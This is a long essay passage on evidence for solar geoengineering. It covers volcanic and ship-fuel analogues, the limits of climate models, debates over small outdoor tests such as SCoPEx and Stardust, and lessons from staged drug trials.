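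A substitute supports a conclusion about the real technology only if the two share the causes of the effect in question. A crash-test dummy has roughly the weight and joints of a person, so engineers can use it to find out how far a driver's head would fly forward in a collision, but not whether the driver would have braked.

To check the inference, researchers can list the causes of the effect they care about and see which ones the substitute lacks. They can estimate how much each difference would change the result, and in which direction. They can also run a model on a past event that they did not use to build it, and compare its output with what happened. A substitute may be suitable for studying one effect but not another, so it makes little sense to call it good or bad in general.

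### Pinatubo

In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and in 1992 the planet cooled by about 0.5 °C. The planet warmed again over the next year or so as the droplets formed from the gas fell out of the stratosphere. The Asian monsoon was much weaker in the summer of 1992, and the ozone layer became measurably thinner.

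The eruption is strong evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, because deliberately added sulphur would also form a layer of droplets that reflects sunlight. It is weaker evidence of how much cooling a given amount would produce. Reflective complains of "a disturbing amount of 'ish'" in the figures, because nobody measured the gas or the cooling precisely.

Pinatubo was also a single pulse, while a deployment would maintain a layer for decades. The droplets fell out before the oceans had time to cool fully, so a permanent layer of the same thickness would cool the planet more than the eruption did. But droplets in a layer that aircraft kept topping up should grow larger than volcanic ones and reflect less sunlight, so each tonne may produce less cooling than it did after the eruption. These two differences have opposite effects, and nobody knows how nearly they cancel.

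A pulse can be badly misleading about rainfall. The monsoon depends partly on the difference in temperature between land and sea, and land cools faster than the sea. When sunlight dims briefly, India cools while the ocean around it stays warm, and less rain falls. If the dimming lasts for decades, the ocean cools too. MacMynowski and colleagues measured this effect in the climate model they used to work out how long a test would take. When they varied the sun's strength over a two-year cycle, Indian rainfall changed about seven times as much per degree of global temperature change as it did under a slow, steady forcing. In a hypothetical case, if decades of injection would cool the planet by one degree and reduce India's rain by 2%, scaling up from a two-year pulse would give a forecast loss of 14%.

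Much of the exaggeration comes from measuring the change in rainfall per degree of temperature change. Over a four-year cycle in the model, each watt of forcing changed rainfall about as much as it did over the long term, but changed temperature about 3.5 times less. Measuring the rainfall change per watt would therefore give a much smaller error. With the two-year cycle, the Indian rainfall response itself was also larger, partly because the forcing peaked in the northern summer.

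The sevenfold figure comes from one model, and MacMynowski and colleagues wanted to see the comparison repeated in others. The direction of the error is more reliable than its size because it has a simple physical explanation. The same error applies to their proposed test, which alternates two years on with two years off and is therefore a series of pulses. If the monsoon weakened during the test, a permanent layer would not necessarily weaken it as much, and researchers would need a model to estimate the permanent effect from the test result.

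The next large eruption could provide better measurements. Reflective's *Develop volcanic rapid response capabilities* proposes preparing to sample the droplets directly as they form and spread. These samples would help modellers correct their treatment of droplet growth, but the eruption would still release its material in a pulse, unlike a sustained deployment.

### The cut in ship-fuel sulphur

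To protect public health, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% on 1 January 2020. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%, or roughly 8 million tonnes a year.

Sulphur from a ship's exhaust forms particles on which water condenses. With more particles, a cloud has more, smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. Ships had therefore been brightening clouds by accident for decades, and the new rule largely stopped them. As an analogue for marine cloud brightening, the rule has an advantage over Pinatubo because the change has lasted. However, the rule removed particles instead of adding them. The particles were also sulphate, while most proposals use sea salt, and they were concentrated where ships sail.

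Recent estimates from climate models have mostly been near 0.1 W/m² of added warming. Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, estimated the forcing at 0.139 W/m² and found that most of it came from changes in clouds. A higher figure of 0.2 W/m² also circulated in 2024, but a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that this was an average over the ocean only. The equivalent global average is about 0.14 W/m².

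Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation*, started from satellite records instead. They trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, on the weather and clouds of 2003 to 2018. They used the networks to predict the clouds that the weather of 2020 to 2022 would have produced if ships had kept burning the old fuel. The real clouds reflected less sunlight than the predicted ones, by 0.074 W/m², counting only three cloudy regions of the Pacific and Atlantic that together cover about 4% of the Earth.

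The team could find this change only after allowing for the weather, because natural variation in the clouds hid most of it in the raw records. They concluded that deliberate cloud brightening would have to be substantial before anyone could detect its effect.

Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, doubt that the agreement near 0.1 means much, because most of the models share assumptions about ship exhaust from the early 2000s. Modellers assume that 2.5% of the sulphur leaves the ship as particles and that these particles are fairly large. But most particles measured in real exhaust are less than 90 billionths of a metre across, and aircraft measurements have found more than 10% of the sulphur in particles within half an hour of leaving the ship.

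Particle size matters because clouds respond to the number of particles rather than their weight. Halving the diameter gives eight times as many particles for the same weight. When Smith and colleagues changed only the size, ships in their model emitted between 10 and 79 times as many particles, and the forcing from the new rule rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31 W/m². Increasing the share of sulphur emitted as particles to 10% raised the forcing to 0.41 W/m².

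| Estimate | Forcing (W/m²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.074 | Satellite records, three regions only |
| Jordan and Henry | 0.139 | Climate model, usual assumptions |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.10 | Climate model, usual assumptions |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.19 to 0.31 | Same model, smaller particles |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.41 | Same model, smaller particles and more sulphur in them |
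| Hansen and others, cited by Smith and colleagues | about 0.5 | Observations |

By their count, eight of the ten estimates from global climate models since 2018 used exhaust assumptions similar enough for the same correction to apply. The eight estimates are therefore not eight independent pieces of evidence. An article in Eos likewise warns that, for solar geoengineering in general, agreement among several models does not justify confidence in the result.

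The higher estimates also fit the satellite records better. With the usual assumptions, Smith and colleagues' model gave changes in the three cloud regions 4 to 40 times smaller than those Zhang's team had found. With the most strongly altered assumptions, the changes were still too small, but only by a factor of about two.

The referee reports on Smith and colleagues' preprint are mixed. An anonymous referee thought that a conclusion about all recent studies, drawn from one model, "may be overstated". Robert Wood of the University of Washington found the work useful but noted that the model spreads exhaust through a whole grid cell at once, whereas a real plume takes about two days to grow that wide. He also asked why ships in this model greatly change the extent and thickness of clouds when deliberate cloud brightening, simulated in the same family of models, hardly changes them. Either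 real clouds respond this differently to the two kinds of particle, which would make the fuel rule a poor analogue for cloud brightening, or one of the two sets of simulations is wrong.

The rule changed emissions across the world's oceans, and six years later the estimates in the table differ by a factor of nearly seven. Critics suspect that the highest estimate includes cloud changes caused by a warmer ocean, which would make it too high. Even with a full-scale event to observe, researchers needed a model to estimate what the clouds would have done without the rule.

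### Field data first or models first

Reflective argues that the models' weaknesses are a reason to run small field experiments. Modellers use the Pinatubo eruption as their benchmark, yet some models fail to reproduce the droplets that scientists observed after it. Droplets grew after some eruptions and shrank after others, and the models do not capture how the smaller droplets develop. Reflective doubts that data from more eruptions would solve this. The models also have errors in their stratospheric winds, so modellers can't easily tell whether a mismatch with observations comes from the droplets or the winds. In a controlled release, scientists would know exactly how much gas they had released and where.

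An aircraft's plume is also narrower than a volcano's and contains no ash. Reflective's *Microphysics box model intercomparison* explains that climate models mix the gas instantly through cells about 100 kilometres across, although the number and size of the droplets depend on the gas's initial concentration. Nobody has tested the models against a real plume of this kind.

Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution* also reports that models differ by a factor of about two in the typical radius of the droplets that the same injections would produce. The models represent droplets in similar ways, which could bias them all in the same direction, as may have happened with ship exhaust. Results from one climate model with a more detailed representation suggested that the usual representation may substantially overestimate the cooling from each tonne injected, especially at high injection rates.

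In *Field Experiments*, Wake Smith (2025) calls the models "crudely parameterized and substantially divergent". He suggests releasing a planeload of gas from a converted business jet, following the plume around the globe for weeks, and repeating the test over several years with different substances and techniques.

Much of the work could be done before any release. Engineers already simulate the air behind aircraft to study condensation trails, but they have rarely applied these methods to emissions in the stratosphere. Reflective plans to simulate the wake, then its break-up over 10 to 30 minutes, and then the spread of the plume over days and weeks, using wind records. It is also examining old flight data from Project Loon, which used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access, to see whether a new balloon experiment would be worthwhile.

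O'Loughlin and Visioni offer a way to decide when modelling is no longer enough. They start with a risk register, a list that ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how much the mistake would matter. An experiment deserves consideration if it addresses something near the top of the list, if laboratory work cannot replace it, and if modellers would use the result. For example, spraying sulphate into sea clouds from above to imitate droplets that sink out of the stratosphere ranks low, because the effect is probably small and scientists could study it after minor eruptions instead.

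The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann object that ARIA never showed that field trials could answer "any of the really important questions" about sustained global use. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that this overlooks the purpose of the trials, which is to correct parts of the models. But they accept that small experiments cannot correct how the models treat large-scale winds. If most of the uncertainty about the monsoon comes from that treatment, better data on droplets will hardly narrow the forecast. Simulating the plume first seems sensible on either view, because it risks nothing and helps show which measurements a release would have to provide.

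### Using a doubtful model to approve its own test

Scientists who need a field test because they do not trust their models seem to reason in a circle when they use the same models to show that the test is safe. Reflective's safety estimates for a ten-tonne release have this problem. Reflective takes a high figure for cooling from the modelling literature, 0.1 °C per million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and scales it down in proportion to get a millionth of a degree. It estimates the loss of rain in the same way, by scaling down the result of a simulation of a huge deployment.

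For a release this small, the circular reasoning does little harm. A good weather-station thermometer is accurate to about 0.3 °C, so the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 300,000 before the thermometer could detect the cooling. Even scientists who strongly distrust a model can believe that its error is smaller than that.

The margin for error shrinks as tests grow. By the same rough scaling, the 25,000-tonne experiment that Reflective has sketched would cool the planet by 0.0025 °C, which leaves room for a roughly 120-fold error. A test with 1.6 million tonnes a year, the amount for the proposed decade at 0.4 W/m², would cool it by 0.16 °C, and a twofold error would use up the margin. The models need the most correction on regional rainfall, the effect that would worry people most in a test of that size.

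Evidence that does not come from the model can avoid this circularity. The 2024 eruption of Ruang, for example, released about 30,000 times as much gas as the ten-tonne experiment would and, according to Reflective, had no measurable effect on the climate. Reflective also says that the releases it has in mind would be at most 2% of the sulphur dioxide the world's aircraft emit in a day. Such comparisons can show that a small release is safe, but not what a deployment would do. They help much less with a new material. No eruption has filled the stratosphere with calcium carbonate, and O'Loughlin and Visioni describe its effect on ozone as a large uncertainty with few observations. The safety case for such a material has to rest mostly on laboratory results, and the first release should be smaller.

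Scaling down in proportion also assumes that the model includes every process that matters. If it leaves one out, the error could be any size, and running the model again would not reveal it.

### Castle Bravo and weapons without tests

American bomb designers made a mistake of this kind in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

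The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated the heavier one, lithium-7, as inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and therefore more fusion. The United States had already set off dozens of nuclear explosions, but this was its first test of a hydrogen bomb with this kind of fuel. The designers could not have found the error by checking their calculations against earlier tests, because the lithium-7 reaction had not mattered in those tests.

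An error by a factor of two and a half was disastrous at Bikini because the safety plans assumed a yield close to the prediction, but it would be trivial for a ten-tonne release of sulphur dioxide.

The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and over the next three decades it maintained its weapons without another. Instead of testing, American weapons laboratories simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers. They also carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as compressing plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and they take old weapons apart to look for signs of ageing.

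Simulation can work here because the laboratories have a record of more than a thousand American nuclear tests. A physicist can run a program on an old test, compare the result with the measurements, and correct the program if they disagree. The laboratories also ask a fairly narrow question, whether a design that worked when new still works after its parts have aged or been replaced. The weapon they are asking about is usually close to one they have already tested. If they changed a design greatly, the old tests would be a weaker check on the program, and a process missing from it could again mislead them. Even for the present weapons, they would have to explode one to fully confirm their confidence.

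Nobody has a comparable record for a new technology. For stratospheric aerosol injection, climate modellers have imperfect measurements of a few large eruptions, all of which came as pulses, and no data from aircraft releases at the scale of a deployment. They also have a broader prediction to make, covering rain, ozone and temperature in every part of the world over decades. They could build a record of plumes through repeated releases, starting with amounts so small that even a very large error in the models would do no harm. That record would help them predict the next plume, but using it to predict the monsoon would be as much of an extrapolation as the forecast for Castle Bravo.

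## Whether a harmless first test leads to deployment

Scientists have tried several times to start a record of small releases, using outdoor tests far too weak to affect the weather. Three of the best-known attempts ended early amid opposition. Hardly anyone claimed the tests would hurt people or the environment, but many opponents worried about what they would lead to.

### SCoPEx

In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to send a balloon up to about 20 kilometres, carrying a gondola steered by propellers. The gondola would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, in a plume about a kilometre long. It would then fly back and forth through the plume while instruments measured how the particles spread, how much light they scattered and how they changed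 the chemistry of the air. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* describes the aim as knowledge that would be relevant if anyone ever used solar geoengineering.

Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. According to the *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, published by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, the committee was to advise whether SCoPEx could go ahead and under what conditions. Its remit included the value of the science, the physical risks and the need to involve the public.

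The team planned its first flight for June 2021, from near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The flight would have released nothing and only tested the balloon and its equipment. In February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in the Nordic countries and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be called off. At the end of March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out.

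In August 2023 the SCoPEx researchers told the advisory committee that they had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. The committee had not rejected it. A former chair writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the research team decided to cancel. Harvard expects to reuse the flight platform for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

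### SPICE and Alameda

A British project had ended in a similar way a decade earlier. SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, planned to float a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up its tether, a hose, to spray out at the top. A much longer hose might one day have carried particles to the stratosphere. The funder postponed the test in September 2011 to let the team consult more widely, and ETC Group campaigned for its cancellation. The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for the delivery method, filed by people connected with the project. The team continued its modelling and laboratory work.

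In April 2024 researchers began testing a machine that sprayed fine droplets of salt water from the deck of a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They hoped such droplets could one day brighten clouds over the sea. Simon's *Startups Want To Cool Earth By Reflecting Sunlight* reports that the test followed about a decade of work and that Sarah Doherty, a University of Washington scientist, directed the programme. City officials halted the spraying within weeks. In June the council voted not to let it resume, even though the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* attributes the closure to outrage among residents who said nobody had consulted them.

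### An objection that safety data cannot meet

Few people disputed that the physical risks were low. Talati, who sat on the SCoPEx committee, writes that the small outdoor experiments proposed in recent years pose no significant risk to people or the environment. When the Saami Council welcomed the end of SCoPEx, it did not mention any danger from the balloon or the chalk. It objected to research on "methods that might result in technology used to manipulate the Earth's atmosphere", and to quick technological fixes in general. The Council said people should cut carbon emissions and live sustainably instead.

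The residents of Alameda complained mainly that nobody had asked them, and the team could have avoided this by asking earlier. The Saami Council's objection is harder to meet because it concerns the purpose of the research. Releasing less dust, or water instead of dust, would not address it. Neither would a thorough safety assessment, because the Council had not denied that the first flight was safe.

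People who oppose a harmless act because of what it will lead to are making a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments have a bad name, because it is easy to imagine a chain of events and hard to show that each step follows from the one before. The version that applies to geoengineering tests makes four claims:

1. A first outdoor test sets a precedent, so later and larger tests are easier to approve.
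2. It builds up expertise, equipment and investments, and with them people who want the work to continue.
3. It weakens the will to cut emissions, so the planet warms further and the demand for artificial cooling grows.
4. A harmless first test therefore makes deployment more likely, and that is a reason to refuse it.

The argument requires only that a harmless first test make deployment more likely, not inevitable. This makes it more plausible than the version that claims inevitability, but also much harder to check.

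### A precedent

Harvard expected SCoPEx to set a precedent. Shaw and Stock call the committee's work "a valuable model for governance of future solar geoengineering experiments". They mean a precedent for reviewing experiments, and a review can end in refusal. But once a review procedure is accepted, any team that passes it has a strong claim to go ahead.

A cancellation can set a precedent too, and the Saami Council hopes that Harvard's decision will. A test can also provoke a ban. Paddison reports in *This company says it can help cool the planet* that a 2022 release in Mexico by the company Make Sunsets led the country to prohibit solar geoengineering experiments.

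Cancelled projects such as SPICE and SCoPEx provide little evidence about whether a harmless first test leads to deployment. Neither led to deployment, but opponents of the research can argue that this is because they were stopped at the start. Tests that went ahead are better evidence. The Russian releases of 2008 to 2010 and the American E-PEACE experiment of 2011 did not lead to larger ones. On the Great Barrier Reef, a first outdoor trial of cloud brightening did lead to more trials, though the project remains research on protecting one reef.

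Researchers have tested ocean fertilisation more often, with about a dozen iron experiments at sea between 1993 and 2009, but nobody has deployed it on a scale large enough to matter to the climate. This record gives some support to the claim that one test leads to another, but very little to the claim that tests lead to deployment. The record is short, though, and the pressure to cool the planet will probably be stronger in 2040 than it was in 2009.

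### Expertise and interests

The claim about interests has the best evidence, most of it from Stardust. Undark's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, who expects its technology to become more valuable as American-led research advances. Janos Pasztor, a former climate diplomat who advised the company in 2024, wrote that its investors may get no return if governments decide against geoengineering. The company and its investors therefore have a financial interest in what governments decide.

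Yedvab told Paddison that a million tonnes of Stardust's particles would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C, cost roughly $10 billion and need replacing every year. On those figures, a full degree of cooling would cost about $20 billion a year. It is a little unclear how much of the work Stardust wants for itself. Pasztor expected it to promise to leave large-scale use to government agencies, but according to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company plans to win government contracts to make, disperse and monitor the particles. Both could be true if governments decided whether to use the particles and hired Stardust to do the work.

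Some of the sharpest criticism comes from scientists who favour outdoor research. Keith and Visioni warn that a decision that should rest on risks and benefits could be "strongly influenced by financial interests and political connections". In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, Visioni attributes Stardust's "overconfidence" to the need to justify its investors' money. Keith likes some of the company's laboratory work but judges its method of dispersing particles to be a few orders of magnitude short of what deployment would need. Two other contributors, Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos, find the company unusually open about its results and think patents are secondary to its plans.

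Keith's criticism also counts against part of the slippery-slope argument. Not all experts become advocates of deployment, and experts are often best able to explain why a product will not work. Keutsch, for example, gave up SCoPEx after spending years on it.

A more serious difficulty is that Stardust attracted investors before it released any of its reflective particles outdoors. It has raised $75 million based on laboratory work, models and the prospect of government contracts. If vested interests push the world towards deployment, banning outdoor tests would leave most of that pressure in place. Opponents would do better to challenge the patents and private funding, as critics of SPICE did when they objected to its patent application. Pasztor suggested that Stardust find a way to give away its intellectual property, as Volvo did with the three-point seat belt.

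### The will to cut emissions

If people come to believe that somebody can cool the planet, they may try less hard to stop warming it. Carbon dioxide would then keep building up, which would make the oceans more acidic and risk a termination shock if the cooling ever failed (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). Yedvab told Paddison that this was a "valid concern", an admission that carries some weight because he has a strong incentive to play it down.

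This part of the argument does not depend on deployment. Suppose a test persuades a government to delay cutting emissions for five years, and the technology then turns out not to work. The delay would cause extra warming, with nothing to offset it.

The evidence is thin. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, some of the more than 650 participants were told about stratospheric aerosol injection. They did more to offset their own emissions than the others did, apparently because the idea alarmed them. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, that people who learn about the technology will do less to cut emissions. But the experiment studied individuals, and an oil company or a finance ministry may react differently, since each would save money by waiting. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of an outdoor test, and the effect of a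 single small test on emissions would be nearly impossible to detect among the effects of fuel prices, elections and wars.

### More deployment, or more harmful deployment

Even if a test makes deployment more likely, it doesn't follow that the test should be refused, because a test can also change which deployments happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that stratospheric aerosol injection is equally likely to be sound or to have a serious flaw, and that without any tests a future government would have a 20% chance of deploying it either way.

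| | Chance of deployment if sound | Chance of deployment if flawed | Overall chance of deployment | Overall chance of a flawed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Test that can reveal the flaw | 40% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Test that cannot reveal the flaw | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |

Both tests raise the chance of deployment to 25%. The test that can reveal the flaw halves the chance of a flawed deployment, while the other raises that chance by giving false reassurance. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a small test could produce results bad enough to stop the programme.

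Sometimes a test produces discouraging results. Scientists on LOHAFEX, the 2009 iron fertilisation experiment, found that their patch of plankton sent little carbon to the deep sea, partly because small crustaceans ate it. This made fertilising that part of the ocean look much less promising. But it did not end commercial interest in the method, and three years later the organisers of the Haida Gwaii release were hoping to earn carbon credits.

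For stratospheric aerosol injection, a small test could reveal that the particles clump together or damage ozone, but not what decades of use would do to the monsoon. Stardust's own scientists, Waxman and colleagues, think that laboratory and small field experiments can reduce the uncertainty about most of the risks to health and atmospheric chemistry. A small test therefore fits the second row of the table for some flaws and the third row for others. Anyone who reports that a test went well should say which flaws it could have found.

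A test can be physically trivial and still be mainly a step towards deployment. O'Loughlin and Visioni advise going outdoors only for an important question that laboratory work cannot settle and whose answer modellers would use. They had scientific value in mind rather than the slippery slope to deployment, but their advice is useful here too. SCoPEx does fairly well by this standard, since the behaviour of a plume and the effect of calcium carbonate on ozone are both poorly known. SPICE does badly. Its water was about as harmless as a release can be, but the test would mostly have shown whether a hose and a balloon worked, which is useful to people who want to deliver particles.

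### The cost of refusing

Supporters of research reply that refusing tests is also risky. Yedvab fears that in a decade governments will have to decide about deployment "without having properly studied it". *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. The paper makes the company's case, and Kushnir and two co-authors, Amyad Spector and Robert Yahav, work for Stardust. The fourth author, Matthew Waxman, is not Eli Waxman, who leads Stardust's science.

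The argument for small tests has some force, regardless of who makes it. A government frightened by a run of deadly heatwaves might deploy an untested method, and small experiments beforehand could reveal bad particles or faulty equipment. But it would learn almost nothing from them about the effects on rainfall. Small tests are therefore less useful than Yedvab suggests, and refusing them would do less harm.

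*From Particles to Policy* (2026), by the same four authors, sketches a phased pathway in which engineers would develop the technology in stages while states practised controlling it together. An opponent could fairly say that this describes the slippery slope from testing to deployment. The authors would probably answer that states would have to authorise a programme jointly, which gives them a chance to refuse. That chance is worth having only if refusal is still politically possible after years of spending and rehearsal.

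Public bodies that refuse tests may also leave the research to companies. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, argues that private firms have shaped the subject because the US government failed to invest in research. Stardust was founded in 2023, the year before SCoPEx ended, so the timing does not prove his point. But universities answer to committees and city councils more readily than private firms do, so protest affects the most open projects most.

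### What the SCoPEx committee learned

The committee had to invent its procedure while the scientists waited to fly. Scientific American lists the five parts of its review as engineering safety, finances, legal issues, scientific merit and engagement with society. Engagement took up much of the committee's time. The committee recommended that future teams begin engagement as early as possible, include social scientists, avoid assuming what local people will worry about, and plan how to respond to what they hear.

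The Alameda test began the month after SCoPEx ended, and according to residents, its organisers had not followed the advice to engage the public early. Physical scientists can also easily make the mistake of guessing at people's concerns. They might bring figures on chalk dust to northern Sweden and find that people there want to talk about humanity's relationship with the Earth.

In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, published in *Science* in August 2024, committee members Jinnah, Talati and colleagues conclude that standardised or centralised rules, made in advance, could lessen the tensions they had met. This seems right, because when each university writes its own rules for each experiment, the rules look tailored to the experiment, and people who object to the whole technology have nowhere else to raise their objections. The entire debate about geoengineering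 then takes place over one small experiment. A public body could hold that debate once, and each team would then only have to show that its experiment fitted the outcome.

Early consultation and common rules would have helped in Alameda, but they wouldn't have reconciled the Saami Council to SCoPEx. Somebody with authority must decide whether an objection to solar geoengineering as a whole is enough to stop one harmless test. Outdoor research would be impossible if such objections always prevailed, but there would be no real consultation if they never could.

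### Field tests in 2026

The main public programme is ARIA's. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists ARIA's stratospheric experiment as "upcoming", planned for 2026 to 2028 in Britain, the United States or both. A weather balloon is to carry a box of mineral dust to an altitude of 15 to 22 kilometres. The box will stay open there for up to a few weeks, then return with the dust still inside. Most of ARIA's other outdoor projects concern clouds or Arctic sea ice.

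This design removes any reasonable worry about the dust, but so did the planned Swedish flight, which was to carry none. ARIA also funds research into how small a test of stratospheric aerosol injection could be and still be useful. Supporters will see this research as an attempt to keep tests small, while opponents will see it as ARIA working out its next step.

Stardust is harder to place, because published accounts disagree about whether it has tested anything outdoors. Poulin calls the matter unclear. Paddison reports that the company has so far kept its tests in the laboratory, while DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* accuses it of outdoor activity without public consultation. The company's own statements, in order, go a long way towards resolving this:

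- In 2023 it told potential investors that it had already conducted outdoor experiments at low altitude with "test particles", according to reporting by Politico that SRM360 cites.
- By March 2025 Yedvab was telling Undark that there had been no outdoor experiments, only "a few outdoor aerial checks" of the dispersal system in flight, without scattering the company's aerosols.
- In an undated email to SRM360 the company described its outdoor work as "measurement equipment system checks" with commercial materials, such as the white smoke used at air shows.
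- In October 2025 Yedvab planned "outdoor contained experiments" from the following April, as E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reported. A modified plane at 18 kilometres would suck in air from the stratosphere and expose the particles to it on board.
- In 2026, after publishing its particle designs, the company told Paddison that it hoped to start outdoor tests in the next few years, and only under government supervision.

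The statements are consistent if the "test particles" were smoke or something like it. Stardust has flown equipment outdoors and released ordinary materials. It says it has not released its reflective particles. The tests planned for April 2026 seem not to have happened, since SRM360 also reports that the company has no current plans for such tests. Stardust has published no data from the earlier flights, so outsiders have to rely on its account of what it released.

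The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an outdoor experiment. Stardust does not count a check of its equipment as one, but SRM360 does, because the work tested equipment outdoors and seems to have been meant to advance deployment. Stardust spoke of experiments to potential investors but of checks to Undark and SRM360.

Yedvab compares his plan for future tests to the testing of life-saving drugs, with very small trials and clear criteria for success before any larger trials. A drug company, however, needs permission before its first trial and can't decide for itself what counts as a trial. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* reports that the investors' presentation gave 2035 as the date for full-scale global deployment, a timetable that Stardust now calls outdated.

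In April 2026 Stardust published guiding principles. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Pasztor called this "more PR than real transparency" without details of how the company applied them. Talati pointed out that no independent party could verify the principles, and added that a coalition of institutions was building a common platform for governing such research. The Swedish flight planned for 2021 would also have been an equipment check, and the SCoPEx committee wanted the public consulted before it took off. Stardust flew its dispersal system without consulting the public, and no committee was able to ask it to.

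## Phased drug trials and monitoring after approval

Yedvab's comparison with drug testing is common because medicine has long experience with staged exposure, in which organisers expose successively larger groups and decide between groups whether to continue. The method has kept many bad drugs off the market, but it has also let some through, and those cases help show what it depends on.

### The phases

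Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator. The trials run in phases. The typical numbers below come from MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* and, for phase 4, from FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients. A placebo is a dummy treatment.

| Stage | People in the trial | Question | Decision at the end |
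|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | What dose is safe, and how much of it reaches the blood? | Whether to try the drug on patients |
| Phase 2 | Up to 100 patients | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Whether a large trial is worthwhile |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 30,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing drug, and what less common side effects does it have? | Whether the FDA approves it |
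| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand patients, besides everyone who buys the drug | Which harms are rare, slow or confined to people the trials left out? | Whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it |

The first three phases together take about seven years, and the FDA's review takes up to another year. Each phase provides information that the next one needs. For example, doctors could not sensibly give a drug to three thousand patients before testing what dose a few dozen people could tolerate.

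According to the FDA, only 25 to 30% of drugs in phase 3 move on to the next phase. Most are therefore stopped between stages, which may not be possible in a trial of a self-sustaining gene drive.

### TGN1412 and the timing of exposure

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated their immune cells, which released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. All six became dangerously ill, and *Living in LALA land?* reports that some suffered permanent injury.

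In this trial, only six men at one hospital received the drug. But the clinic dosed them within minutes of each other, so the others already had the drug in their blood by the time the first was plainly ill. If the staff had waited a day after the first infusion, they would probably have injured only one man and learned the same thing. Exposing many people to the same fault at the same moment, known as correlated exposure, removes most of the protection that a small first group is supposed to give.

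The dose had looked cautious because the developers had set it at a fraction of the amount they expected to be harmless, judging by tests on monkeys. *TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, lists the warnings they missed. The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, and the developers had done too few tests on human cells. Scientists later suggested that the antibody's target, a molecule called CD28, occurs on different cells in humans and in the monkeys, so the monkeys lacked a cause of the harm and were a poor substitute for people.

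An inquiry chaired by Sir Gordon Duff strongly influenced later first-in-human trials, and staggered dosing became the norm. One volunteer receives the drug, and the staff wait before giving it to others. This protects the other volunteers even when the dose calculation is wrong. But like any scaling up in steps, it misses slow harms, such as a cancer that appears after ten years.

The FDA is now trying to bring drugs to their first human test sooner. In June 2026 it issued draft guidance on choosing the first dose (AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026)) and proposed a pilot scheme in which companies would prepare their applications with research institutions. It also said that some companies had submitted more manufacturing data than a first trial needs, and that companies could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what the FDA requires at that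 stage (FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026)). The FDA may be right, but if it is wrong about some drug, the wait after the first volunteer is dosed limits the harm.

### The rule of three

Investigators run larger trials partly to find rarer harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms a fraction p of the people who take it, and a trial gives it to n people. The chance that the drug seriously harms none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if investigators see no serious harm in n people, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three.

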